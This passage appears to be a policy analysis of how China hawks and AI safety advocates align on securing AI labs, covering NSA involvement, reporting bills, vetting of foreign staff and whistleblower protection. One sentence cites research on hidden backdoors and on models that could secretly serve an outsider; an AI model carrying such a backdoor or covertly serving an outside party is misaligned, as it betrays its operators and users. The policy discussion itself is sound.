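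China hawks and AI safety advocates look like allies on technical security. Arnold, Aschenbrenner, and Harris and Harris all want the NSA to help protect the labs. Arnold points to a bipartisan bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, that would have the NSA write a security playbook for the most sensitive AI systems. Mahmood built much of his testimony on the work of people who study AI risk, citing Epoch AI's measurements, Anthropic's research on hidden backdoors, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on models that could secretly serve an outsider. His case for protecting whistleblowers relies on the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who asked in 2024 for the freedom to warn the public about AI.

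Reporting rules have also brought the two sides together, as in S. 5601, the bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand, and in the April questions to nine companies about both spies and misbehaving models. Both texts leave open what a lab should do about a Chinese engineer who passes its checks, which may be why the two sides could agree. The agreement could break down if the companies' answers show that many Chinese citizens have access to the best models. Hawks might then want that number cut, while safety advocates might want more controls on what anyone can copy.

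The disagreement has probably blocked little of the alliance's legislation so far. Its more visible effect has been to limit what China hawks and AI safety advocates ask for together. The bills both camps can support require labs to report their vetting or offer them guidance on it. They set no minimum standard, because one would have to specify how labs treat non-citizens, which the camps disagree about.

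Vetting may also discourage foreign researchers from reporting security flaws to the government. Harris and Harris learned about weak security from insiders, some of whom believed their employers were trying to crack down on anyone suspected of talking to the government. A foreign researcher on a visa who reports a flaw could be fired and might then have to leave the country. If she also expects officials to treat her as a suspect, she is unlikely to call them. Nobody has measured how many warnings are lost this way. Protection against retaliation, which Mahmood and the labs' own whistleblowers both want, would only partly help her unless it also let her stay in the country while someone investigated her complaint.
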